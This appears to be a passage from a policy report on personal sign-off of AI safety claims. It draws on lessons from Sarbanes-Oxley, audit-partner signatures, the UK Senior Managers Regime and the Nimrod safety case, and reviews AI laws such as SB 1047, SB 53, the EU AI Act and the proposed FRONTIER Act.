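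### One signature, joint signatures or signed sections

The simplest arrangement is for one person to sign for the whole claim. Outsiders then know whom to ask, and the signatory has a strong reason to ask questions before signing. But no single person can check evidence on biology, cybersecurity and misalignment in any depth. The signatory will have to rely on other people's work, and will blame those people after a failure.

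With joint signatures, two or more people each sign the whole claim. Anthropic comes close to this by requiring both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer to approve a Risk Report. Joint signatures can combine one person's knowledge with another's power, and they offer real protection if the company treats any signer's refusal as a veto. But each person may sign because the others have, so adding signers may reduce the scrutiny a document gets.

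Under the third arrangement, specialists sign the sections they know, and one person answers for the whole. This lead signatory doesn't have to repeat the specialists' work, but must sign a separate statement that the sections support the overall conclusion. This means checking that every section describes the same version of the model and that the assumptions in one section match the work reported in another. For example, the statistician may have assumed 300 independent tests when the engineer ran 30 requests in ten wordings each. Both sections could pass a careful review, and the overall conclusion would still be wrong.

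This arrangement fits AI safety claims best, because the evidence comes from several fields and mistakes can easily be missed where those fields meet. It works only if the lead signatory is answerable for those mistakes. Otherwise, nobody answers for the overall conclusion. Specialists also need a way to refuse to sign or to sign with a reservation, and the reservation has to stay attached to the document when it reaches the decision-maker.

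### The case against a personal signature

Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to the part of a car designed to absorb the force of a crash. A safety officer who signs under pressure, without the power to stop a release, would be in this position, and the company might find it convenient to have someone else to blame.

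This objection is strong when the signatory has no power, but much weaker if they can refuse to sign, the record shows who overruled them, and the company remains liable too. Thompson argues that several people can be responsible for the same outcome, so one signature need not excuse anyone else.

Signatories may also write to protect themselves. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that experts under increasing scrutiny become preoccupied with risks to their own reputations. A nervous signatory could add caveats until the claim no longer ruled anything out. Requiring a threshold, confidence level and lapse date makes this harder, because readers can easily see if one is missing. Punishing carelessness but not honest error also helps. Power wanted institutions to accept that competent judgements sometimes turn out badly. Some extra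 hedging still seems likely, though system cards already contain a lot of it without anyone's signature.

Personal sign-off could also drive away the specialists a company most needs. Company directors have long raised a similar concern about lawsuits. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found in *Outside Director Liability* (2006) that outside directors of American public companies very rarely paid damages from their own pockets, and that the main harms were lost time, aggravation and damage to their reputations. This suggests that people may overestimate the financial danger. But fear is enough to make someone decline, and AI safety specialists have other jobs to choose from. If the most careful people refuse to sign, the company will have to rely on less careful ones.

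Companies can reduce this danger by asking specialists to sign only for work they know, covering their legal costs for honest mistakes, and protecting those who refuse. Anthropic already promises protection from retaliation to staff who report violations of its policy, and lets them report anonymously. Someone who declines to sign would need similar protection, but cannot be anonymous. The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives at financial firms answerable for defined areas, is one source of some evidence on how people respond to being personally answerable.

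### The ransomware claim again

The claim about Larch 3.2 consists of three statements: the test result, the failure rate inferred from it, and the judgement that real requests resemble the test requests. The company must decide whether to release the model on that basis.

| Arrangement | Who signs what | Who has to ask about the reworded requests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company only | Nobody signs; the card uses "we" | Nobody in particular | No one can explain who accepted the claim |
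| One signature | The chief executive signs all three statements | The chief executive, who may not know to ask | Too little knowledge |
| Joint signatures | The chief executive and the safety officer both sign all three | Both, though each may leave it to the other | Shared responsibility can become nobody's |
| Signed sections | The engineer signs the first statement, the statistician the second and the safety officer the third; the safety officer also signs for the whole | The statistician, whose calculation depends on it, and then the safety officer | Slower, and the safety officer needs real power |

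Signed sections would not guarantee that someone catches the mistake, since the statistician might sign without opening the test plan. But she would be signing a statement that the tests were independent, so she would have an obvious reason to ask how the engineer wrote the requests. If she didn't ask, investigators could start with her signed statement after the attack.

In the last arrangement, the chief executive signs only the decision to release, because the chief executive's job is to decide how much risk to accept, not to measure the failure rate. Suppose the safety officer refuses to sign because she doubts that real criminals write requests like those in the test. Unless she has a veto, the chief executive can still launch, but must sign a decision that records her refusal and the reasons for overruling it. At OpenAI, a record like this would show which person or people acted as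 "Leadership" for that decision.

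## What personal signatures have changed in other industries

If the people behind Larch 3.2 had signed their sections, investigators would know whom to question. It is less certain that signing would have made the statistician open the test plan. Company executives, auditors and bankers have had to put their names to statements for years, so there is some evidence on whether having to sign changes what people do beforehand.

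The evidence is hard to interpret because governments tend to introduce signature requirements after a scandal, together with many other reforms, so conduct may improve for reasons unrelated to the signature. Some of the evidence was also wrong. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and colleagues reported that people fill in forms more honestly when they sign at the top instead of the bottom. Their own larger replication failed, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 after other researchers found signs of fabricated data.

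### Executives who certify the accounts

Enron and WorldCom, two large American companies, collapsed in 2001 and 2002 after reporting profits they had not made. Their former chief executives denied knowing about the fraud. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes ignorance harder to plead. Under section 302, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must each sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report. Each of them states that:

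- they have reviewed the report;
- as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and leaves out nothing that would make it misleading;
- as far as they know, the financial statements fairly present the company's condition;
- they are responsible for the company's internal controls, have evaluated them and have reported their conclusions;
- they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses in those controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in them.

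The second and third statements depend on what the officer knows, so an officer who knows very little could sign them honestly. The fourth makes this much harder, because an officer can't truthfully claim to have evaluated the controls without having someone test them. Many executives also collect similar certificates from their subordinates before signing.

Section 906 adds a shorter statement, backed by criminal penalties, in which the officers certify that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies this knowing it is untrue faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and twenty years if the false certification is wilful. An officer who was careless but believed the report commits no crime under this section.

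Gerald Lobo and Jian Zhou compared companies' accounts before and after these rules in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (2006). They looked at accruals, the entries that record income or costs before any cash changes hands. Accruals require estimates, so managers can choose ones that flatter the results. After the Act, companies did this less and recognised losses sooner.

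In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that manipulation through accruals rose until 2002 and then fell. But companies increasingly met profit targets by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The resulting accounts are accurate, so an executive can certify them safely, even though the decisions behind them may hurt the company.

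Both studies compare the years before and after the whole Act, which also created a new regulator for auditors, so they cannot show how much of the change came from the certificates. In the summer of 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, ordered the top executives of 947 large companies to swear to their accounts, which allowed a narrower test. Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found no meaningful reaction in share prices in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007). Beverly Hirtle studied the 42 bank holding companies covered by the order and found that certification raised their share prices, perhaps because outsiders find a bank's accounts especially hard to judge. Share prices can show whether investors learned something from the oath, but not whether the executives prepared their accounts more carefully.

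The criminal penalties can reach twenty years in prison, but they are hard to apply because prosecutors must prove what the signatory knew. HealthSouth, an American hospital company, had overstated its earnings by billions of dollars. Its former chief executive, Richard Scrushy, had certified the accounts, and its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him. His lawyers blamed his subordinates, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

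### Auditors who sign in their own names

An audit partner leads the team that checks a company's accounts. British audit reports used to carry only the firm's name, but since 2009 the partner has had to sign personally. This change is a better test of the effect of signing than Sarbanes-Oxley, because partners already led audits before they had to sign.

The best-known favourable result comes from *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013), which compared British companies' accounts and audits before and after the signature rule. Abnormal accruals, meaning accruals larger than a company's business would predict, fell significantly. Companies were less likely to narrowly meet an earnings target, auditors qualified their reports more often, and reported earnings became more informative to investors. To rule out a general trend, the paper also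 compared the British companies with matched companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe, and the results mostly held.

Audit fees also rose significantly. One possible explanation, from a passage of the paper quoted in the law firm Cooley's article *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*, is that a partner who feels more accountable may have the team do more work. If so, companies were paying for extra checking, which is what a signature should produce. But the rule took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful, and a comparison with matched companies corrects for this only if the crisis affected both groups in the same way.

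Blay, Notbohm and colleagues (2014), in *Audit quality effects of an individual audit engagement partner signature mandate*, found no comparable effect in the Netherlands, which had no tradition of partner signatures before it made them compulsory. They compared Dutch audits under the mandate with earlier ones and with audits in Britain, which had not yet adopted its own rule, and found no substantial change in several measures of audit quality. They also tested whether the study was too small to detect an effect, and concluded that an economically significant one was unlikely.

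American regulators chose a weaker requirement. Since 2017, audit firms have had to name the partner on a public form, but the report still carries the firm's signature. *What's in a Name?* (2019), by Lauren Cunningham, Chan Li and colleagues, examined the first results using several comparison groups and found little evidence that naming partners had changed audit quality or fees. Li also co-wrote the favourable British study.

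| Study | Rule | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcello and Li | British partners sign | Earlier years; matched American and European companies | Better audits, higher fees |
| Blay and colleagues | Dutch partners sign | Earlier years; British companies | No substantial change |
| Cunningham and colleagues | American partners are named on a form | Several comparison groups | Little evidence of change |

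The difference between signing and being named cannot explain the whole pattern, since Dutch partners signed too. A signature may add little where partners already expect to be held responsible. American partners faced inspections and lawsuits before anyone published their names, and their firms always knew who had led an audit.

The same British rule may also have helped outsiders. *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts’ Information Environment* (2017) compared British companies with companies in France, Germany and the Netherlands, where partners had been signing for at least two years, and found that more analysts began to follow the British companies. But *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, a later American study, fairly describes the earlier findings from other countries as mixed. A signature probably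 helps in some places and does little in others, and the one clearly favourable result came with higher audit fees.

### Named managers in British finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators could fine a bank but had trouble showing which executive was at fault. A parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The government responded with the Senior Managers Regime. According to the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report*, it began with banks in March 2016 and reached insurers in December 2018. Most other financial firms followed a year later.

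The regime starts with a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager, which has legal force and sets out the parts of the business that person answers for. The firm must also keep a map of how these responsibilities fit together, so that a regulator can see whether anything important has not been assigned to anyone. Unlike a Sarbanes-Oxley certificate, neither document requires the manager to vouch for a particular result.

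To punish a manager under the resulting duty, a regulator has to show that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for that part of the business, and that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. A manager who took those steps cannot be punished under the duty, even if the firm fails badly. The government originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

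The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, reached a positive verdict in its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). About 95% of the 120 firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on individual behaviour. Reid points out in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that those 120 were less than a tenth of roughly 1,500 regulated firms. The people Reid interviewed for the article all asked to remain anonymous because the subject was sensitive. A more basic problem with the survey is that firms were telling their own supervisor whether its rules worked. Their answers are evidence that managers noticed the regime, but no survey of this kind could show whether banks became safer.

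Enforcement has been slow. The authority regards the regime mainly as a tool for supervision, according to Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020), and acknowledges that cases take a long time. Three well-known cases give an idea of what regulators punish:

- In 2018, regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £640,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower.
- In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, about £82,000. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that the bank was managing its main supplier properly, including getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready.
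- In 2025, a tribunal upheld a ban on Staley from senior roles in finance, because he had approved a letter from Barclays to the regulator that contained misleading statements about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein.

Abarca's case is the most relevant to a technical signatory. The regulator only had to show that he had relied on a supplier's assurances without testing them properly, not that he knew the system would fail. Staley's case is the closest to sign-off itself, because he was punished for approving a statement that somebody else had drafted.

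Firms have also complained about the cost. In HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025), the government proposed reducing the burden without weakening the regime's overall effect on standards. It has not proposed dropping the requirement to name responsible managers.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded within minutes, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot pipe in a compartment without a fire suppression system. Engineers had introduced the flaws that made this possible in three rounds of work between about 1969 and 1989.

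The aircraft had a safety case, completed only the year before the accident. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, investigated the accident for the British government and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concludes that a competent one would have identified the danger and prevented the deaths.

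| Task | Who did it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the analysis | BAE Systems, the manufacturer | Left many hazards unresolved and concealed how many |
| Check it independently | QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Signed off without reading any of the reports |
| Accept it and deal with the remaining hazards | The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team | Did not read the reports carefully, then misjudged the fatal hazard |

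BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", with work still to do, and 30% "Unclassified". The groups overlapped, and Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot pipe, was in both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained.

Either of the other two organisations could have discovered this by opening the reports. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, where he asked no intelligent questions. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the parties signed off the supposedly complete document "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

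The project team then had to deal with the open hazards itself. Its managers had handed the work to a fairly junior civilian, with little supervision. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that the inquiry found he assessed hazards in a "slapdash" way and covered up his mistakes when he noticed them. The team classed H73 as "Tolerable". The crews and engineers at the Nimrods' home base, who knew the aircraft best, had no part in the safety case, and few of them knew it existed.

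The common cause of this lack of care was that nearly everyone assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Reading the reports seems like a formality to people who think they already know the answer. In November 2004, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call, but the assumption persisted. The ministry was also cutting costs and reorganising at the time. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), another of Haddon-Cave's speeches, describes an organisation so complex that it was difficult to work out who was accountable for what.

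The signatures did help afterwards, because the inquiry could say precisely who had approved what, and on what basis. It criticised ten people by name, five from the ministry, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ. The consequences were milder than the criticism. The leader of the project team, who had not taken reasonable care in signing off the safety case, had been promoted by the time the report appeared. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for its own failings and apologised.

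The government accepted 80 of the inquiry's 84 recommendations. In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave (*Nimrod Review*, 2009) welcomed a new system of "duty holders", named people who answer for the risk to life from the aircraft they operate. A new military aviation regulator began work in April 2010. The UK MAA's *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) reports that one of the four rejected recommendations was to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe.

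British defence procedures also define different kinds of approval. Someone who "agrees" a safety report confirms that, as far as they know, it fairly describes the situation. Someone who "endorses" it confirms that it meets policy and good practice, and someone who "authorises" it accepts responsibility for issuing it. If QinetiQ's staff had been asked to sign the words "I have read these reports and checked the risk ratings", they would have had to read the reports or tell an obvious lie.

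### What carries over to AI

Of these cases, the Nimrod is the closest to AI. An outside adviser, a busy customer and a developer with a commercial interest all approved a long technical document whose central claim nobody could check by waiting a few months. The "safe anyway" assumption also has a counterpart in METR's reassuring view of Claude Opus 4.6, which rested partly on months of public use without apparent harm. Those months are evidence of safety, but 30 years of safe flights did not rule out the Nimrod fire, and a few months of safe use is even weaker evidence against a rare disaster.

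The fatal hazard in the Nimrod case was on BAE Systems' list, so a careful reader would have found it, but an AI company's list may be missing the hazard that matters. A signatory could read every page without discovering the omission, so requiring people to read what they sign would fix the Nimrod kind of failure but not the failure to list a hazard.

The British audit result is harder to apply to AI. Accountants have detailed rules on what counts as a misstatement, auditors have standards for how to look for one, and a company that gets its accounts wrong may have to correct them publicly. Partners therefore know what extra work to do when they feel more exposed. AI has much less of this. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that methods for AI safety cases were at an early stage and needed more research before anyone could establish best practices. An anxious signatory might commission more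 tests of the kind the company already runs, which would raise the cost without showing whether those tests resemble real use.

Criminal penalties modelled on section 906 would work badly for AI safety claims for the same reason. Prosecutors struggled to prove what an executive knew about false accounts, even with established rules on what the accounts should have contained. Proving that someone knew "the risk is low" was false would be harder still when competent experts disagree about the risk. Penalties make more sense for the factual parts of a claim, for example when a signatory certifies that a test produced no failures after seeing a record of two.

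A reasonable-steps test could work sooner, but it is weaker when there are few companies to compare. A regulator can compare a bank's conduct with that of hundreds of others, while only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. If all of them skip a check, skipping it will look reasonable. Some steps can still be judged without relying on industry practice. Abarca's case depended on whether he had obtained enough assurance from a supplier, and a regulator could ask the same question about an AI executive who accepted a contractor's test results without asking how the contractor produced them.

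The statement of responsibilities is the easiest part to copy, because it requires no agreement on how to measure the danger. OpenAI could name the person who makes the decisions its framework assigns to "Leadership", and Google DeepMind could do the same for its "governance function".

After Sarbanes-Oxley, executives stopped adjusting the accounts and instead changed the business itself, which their signed certificates didn't cover. An AI company that signs claims only about public release may similarly come under pressure to take more risks with models it uses internally. There is no direct evidence of this yet, but the possibility is a good reason to require sign-off for internal use as well.

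For Larch 3.2, the most useful practice to borrow would be a few sentences above each signature stating what the signer did. The statistician would certify that she had read the test plan and checked that the 300 requests were independent. Investigators could verify the first statement from the file records and the second from the plan, whether or not experts agreed on how safe Larch was.

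## Which signatures and named roles the law requires

The statistician at Larch's developer would be signing voluntarily. In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required a senior officer of every large AI developer to sign a similar statement, including an account of what the officer had checked. The governor vetoed it. Since then, lawmakers have been more willing to require signatures from outside auditors than from the people who run the companies.

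### The officer's statement that California nearly required

State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, mainly covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), each developer would have sent the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance every year, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The statement had to contain:

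- an assessment of the "critical harms" the model might reasonably cause or enable, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure doing at least $500 million of damage;
- an assessment of the risk that the company could follow its own safety protocol and still fail to prevent those harms;
- a description of how the officer had verified compliance, with the materials the officer reviewed, the tests behind the statement and contact details for any outside parties the company relied on.

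The second item is a statement of residual risk, so the officer would have had to do more than report that the company followed its rules. The third would have shown whether the officer had signed carelessly, because the Attorney General would have had the officer's account of the review on file. The bill set no minimum amount of reading, so an officer could lawfully have written "I read a two-page summary and spoke to the head of safety". QinetiQ's staff never had to write such an account for the Nimrod.

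The officer would have vouched for both facts and judgements, without having to separate them. Whether the company kept its test records is a question of fact. But the bill also required developers to take reasonable care and forbade them to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a statement of compliance would have implied a judgement that the risk was reasonable.

The timing requirement was weaker than the content requirements. The first statement was due within 30 days after the developer released the model or began using it for anything beyond training and testing. This rule covered internal use, which many release procedures neglect, but it did not require anyone to sign before release, so an officer could have signed a month after the decision.

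SB 1047 would also have required each developer to designate senior personnel responsible for making employees and contractors comply. From January 1, 2026, an independent auditor would have audited each developer every year and assessed whether it had actually given those people authority. The lead auditor would have had to sign the report and certify its results. The officer, the designated personnel and the auditor would each have answered for something different, much as in the signed-sections arrangement for Larch.

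An earlier draft, reproduced by the legislation tracker LegiPlex, required the officer to submit a certification "under penalty of perjury" to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Wiener's August 2024 amendments removed the perjury penalty and changed the legal standard for developers. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the amended bill created no new criminal liability and replaced the "certifications" with "statements" submitted to the Attorney General.

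Dropping the criminal penalty mattered less than it might seem, because neither draft would have made an honest mistake about the risk a crime. The criminal penalties in Sarbanes-Oxley have the same limit. The penalty would have mattered most for false statements about plain facts, such as an officer listing reports they had never opened. The useful part, the account of what the officer did, remained.

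Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. His veto message objected chiefly to regulating models by their size and cost, rather than to the officer's signature. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, attributes the veto to resistance from technology groups and some of California's members of Congress.

### What the states passed instead

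Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law by the same senator. McGuireWoods' *California's First-in-the-Nation Frontier AI Law Sets Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025) describes it as the first state law with safety, transparency and incident-reporting rules for the most advanced AI systems. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

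California's SB 53 does not include the earlier requirements for an officer's statement and an annual audit. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that the law is meant to have companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what they say. The company publishes a frontier AI framework and a report on each new model. It also regularly sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, but no individual has to sign any of these documents.

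The framework must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. A developer could name the executive who accepts residual risk in that description. It could also write "the appropriate governance function", as Google DeepMind does, which doesn't tell outsiders who accepts the risk.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 largely follow the Californian model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the three laws, notes that New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep up-to-date filings with a state agency about their ownership and business. The state can use these filings to identify whom to sue, but not who decided that the model was safe enough.

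Unlike California, Illinois will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, although the state does not license the auditors. The Forum's comparison mentions no requirement for a developer's officer to sign in any of the three states.

Two other Californian bills covered the certifiers and auditors of AI developers. SB 813, as debated in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and an early version offered certified developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither passed that year. Both would have made it easier to find out who audited a model and whether that auditor was competent, but neither was designed to identify the person at the developer who accepted the result.

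### Europe assigns the responsibilities but asks for no signature

The European Union comes closest to telling companies how to assign responsibility. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers can show that they comply by joining the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. In the Code, "signatories" are the companies that join, not individuals who sign safety claims.

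Its safety chapter covers the most capable models. One commitment requires each company to define who is responsible for managing severe risks at every level of the organisation. The Code presumes that a company has done this properly if it makes assignments along these lines:

| Responsibility | Who could hold it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, such as its risk or audit committee |
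| Ownership of the risk | Executives who run the activities that create it, such as the head of research or of product |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research or product development |
| Assurance that the system works | A head of internal audit or someone similar, with outside help where appropriate |

METR's template for a hypothetical developer uses the same division, which resembles the British statement of responsibilities for bank managers. Keeping the monitoring executive out of product development is sensible because it gives that person less reason to want a quick launch.

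The company describes the allocation in the framework it sends to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. But the executive who owns a risk doesn't have to sign the report on a particular model. An investigator could learn that the head of research owned the ransomware risk, but not whether she had ever accepted the claim that safeguards fail on fewer than 1% of requests. The Commission would also have fewer enforcement options than a British bank regulator, which can punish the responsible manager as well as the firm.

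The AI Act itself creates one more role, the representative. A developer based outside the EU generally has to appoint one inside it, by written mandate, before putting a general-purpose model on the market. The representative verifies that the developer has prepared its technical documentation and met its obligations, keeps a copy of the documentation for the authorities, and must end the mandate if it believes the developer is breaking the rules. It can be a company, and it usually has no part in the developer's decisions. For an American developer, the only party with an explicit legal duty to verify the paperwork may therefore be a hired firm in the EU.

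### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed rules on signatures since SB 1047 are in a bill before the US Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four co-sponsors on July 23, 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees that day, and shows no further action by early September. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

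The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by size. A "large" developer has had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers need an annual audit of whether they followed their own framework. Very large developers also need a licensed independent verifier to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. An earlier discussion draft, which the Future of Privacy Forum analysed, assigned both tasks to the verifier.

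| Document | Who signs | What the signature covers | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Lead auditor | The results of the audit | The developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to federal officials | Yearly, from a year after enactment |
| Assessment report | The verifier's lead partner | Four statements about the report and the verifier | A new Under Secretary of Commerce and the developer, at the same time | At least every six months |
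| Developer's response to the assessment | Nobody | – | The verifier | Within 14 days of the assessment |
| Opinion on that response | The verifier's lead partner | Whether the developer's actions are adequate | The developer, which passes it on | Within seven days of the response |
| Post-assessment report | Nobody | – | The Under Secretary | Within 30 days of the assessment |
| Report on a new model | Nobody | – | The public | By the time of release |

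The verifier's first signature could take two years from enactment, plus the time it takes to license a verifier. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write the licensing rules, developers have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, and the first assessment could take another six months.

### What the auditor and the verifier attest

The lead auditor certifies "the results of the audit", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied with its framework, describe any material deviations, explain the audit's methods, and list everyone who worked on the audit. The natural reading is that the certification covers all of this.

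The auditor must closely examine the company's internal controls and report on "its designation and empowerment of senior personnel" to carry out the framework, which bears directly on who answers for safety inside the company. SB 1047 had almost the same wording. "Empowerment" is the more valuable term, because a title on an organisation chart would not satisfy a serious auditor. She would want to know whether the safety officer can delay a launch, who can dismiss them, and what happened the last time they objected. At OpenAI, she would presumably ask how often "Leadership" had overruled the Safety Advisory Group.

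SB 1047 separately required developers to designate senior personnel, but the FRONTIER Act only requires the framework to cover "internal governance practices". An auditor who found that nobody was responsible could report weak controls, but the developer might not have broken any rule unless it had promised in its framework to appoint someone. The Under Secretary could require an appointment in the minimum requirements for frameworks, which the bill gives that official 180 days to write.

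The verifier's lead partner certifies that:

- the report is accurate and doesn't omit any material information;
- the verifier was qualified to do the assessment;
- the verifier has no conflicts of interest, as the regulations define them;
- the assessment complied with the regulations.

Three of these concern the verifier itself, and the partner is in a good position to know whether they are true. Accuracy is much harder to promise. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, an executive certifies the accounts only to the best of their knowledge. The partner's certificate has no such qualification, even though much of the report will rest on records the developer supplied. If the developer withheld a failed test, the partner could sign a false certificate in good faith. The duty to describe any limits on access helps only when the partner knows something is missing.

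The judgement on whether the developer's safeguards are adequate appears in the body of the report, not in the four statements. The partner signs it more directly a few weeks later. After receiving the assessment, the developer has 14 days to explain what it has done or will do about the verifier's recommendations, and the partner then signs an opinion on whether those actions are adequate. If the verifier later concludes that an earlier assessment no longer holds, for instance because the model has gained a new ability, it has seven days to report this. The developer responds again, and the partner signs another opinion.

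"Adequate" has an odd meaning here, because the bill defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A cybersecurity specialist may be able to judge how often safeguards fail, but weighing the value of a better chatbot against a small chance of disaster is a different kind of judgment. At Larch's developer, the chief executive decided how much risk to accept and signed that decision. Under this definition, an outside partner would sign an opinion on much the same trade-off, and no executive would have to sign anything on it.

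### Nobody at the developer has to sign

The bill does not require any officer of the developer to sign anything. The closest requirement is an annual registration with the Under Secretary, in which a large developer gives the names and contact details of its primary, secondary and tertiary points of contact. The primary contact is responsible for "receiving inquiries", so a lawyer or lobbyist could fill the role. The public register omits the contacts' names and contact details.

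The imbalance is clearest in the post-assessment report. The developer writes the report, which must include the name, business address, email address and telephone number of the verifier and its lead partner but doesn't have to name anyone who works for the developer.

There is a reasonable case for relying on a verifier rather than an officer's signature. The verifier is more independent, while an officer under pressure to launch might sign regardless of the risks. The company remains liable for breaking the rules, and nobody can make a junior safety officer a scapegoat for signing if no safety officer has to sign. The verifier must also refer any imminent catastrophic risk it finds to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model.

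In financial reporting, executives certify the accounts and auditors give an opinion on them, so investigators can compare what each of them said if the accounts turn out to be false. Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would give an opinion on a plan that no individual at the company had vouched for. Only people inside the company know which tests they ran and didn't report, and the bill doesn't require any of them to sign a statement that the verifier has seen everything.

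The Under Secretary might be able to require a signature by regulation, since the bill lets that official set the format and procedures for reports. A developer could object that making an executive personally vouch for a report goes well beyond its format. Congress could more safely write the requirement into the bill, perhaps by applying SB 1047's description of what the officer reviewed to the post-assessment report.

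States might not be able to fill the gap. The bill would stop them from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers over disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law this clause targets. An officer's statement like the one in SB 1047 consists largely of such disclosures, so a state that tried to revive it would probably lose in court.

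### The White House accord and the British proposals

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six leading executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The executives signed a promise about how their companies will be run, without vouching for any model. The accord could still matter here if the board committees insist on knowing who approved a release, but no law requires a company to ask.

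Britain has no law on frontier AI safety, and the AI Security Institute relies on companies' cooperation to test their models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report published on November 18 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's protection against AI risks, including the lack of independent verification of safety claims and the lack of safety evidence before release.

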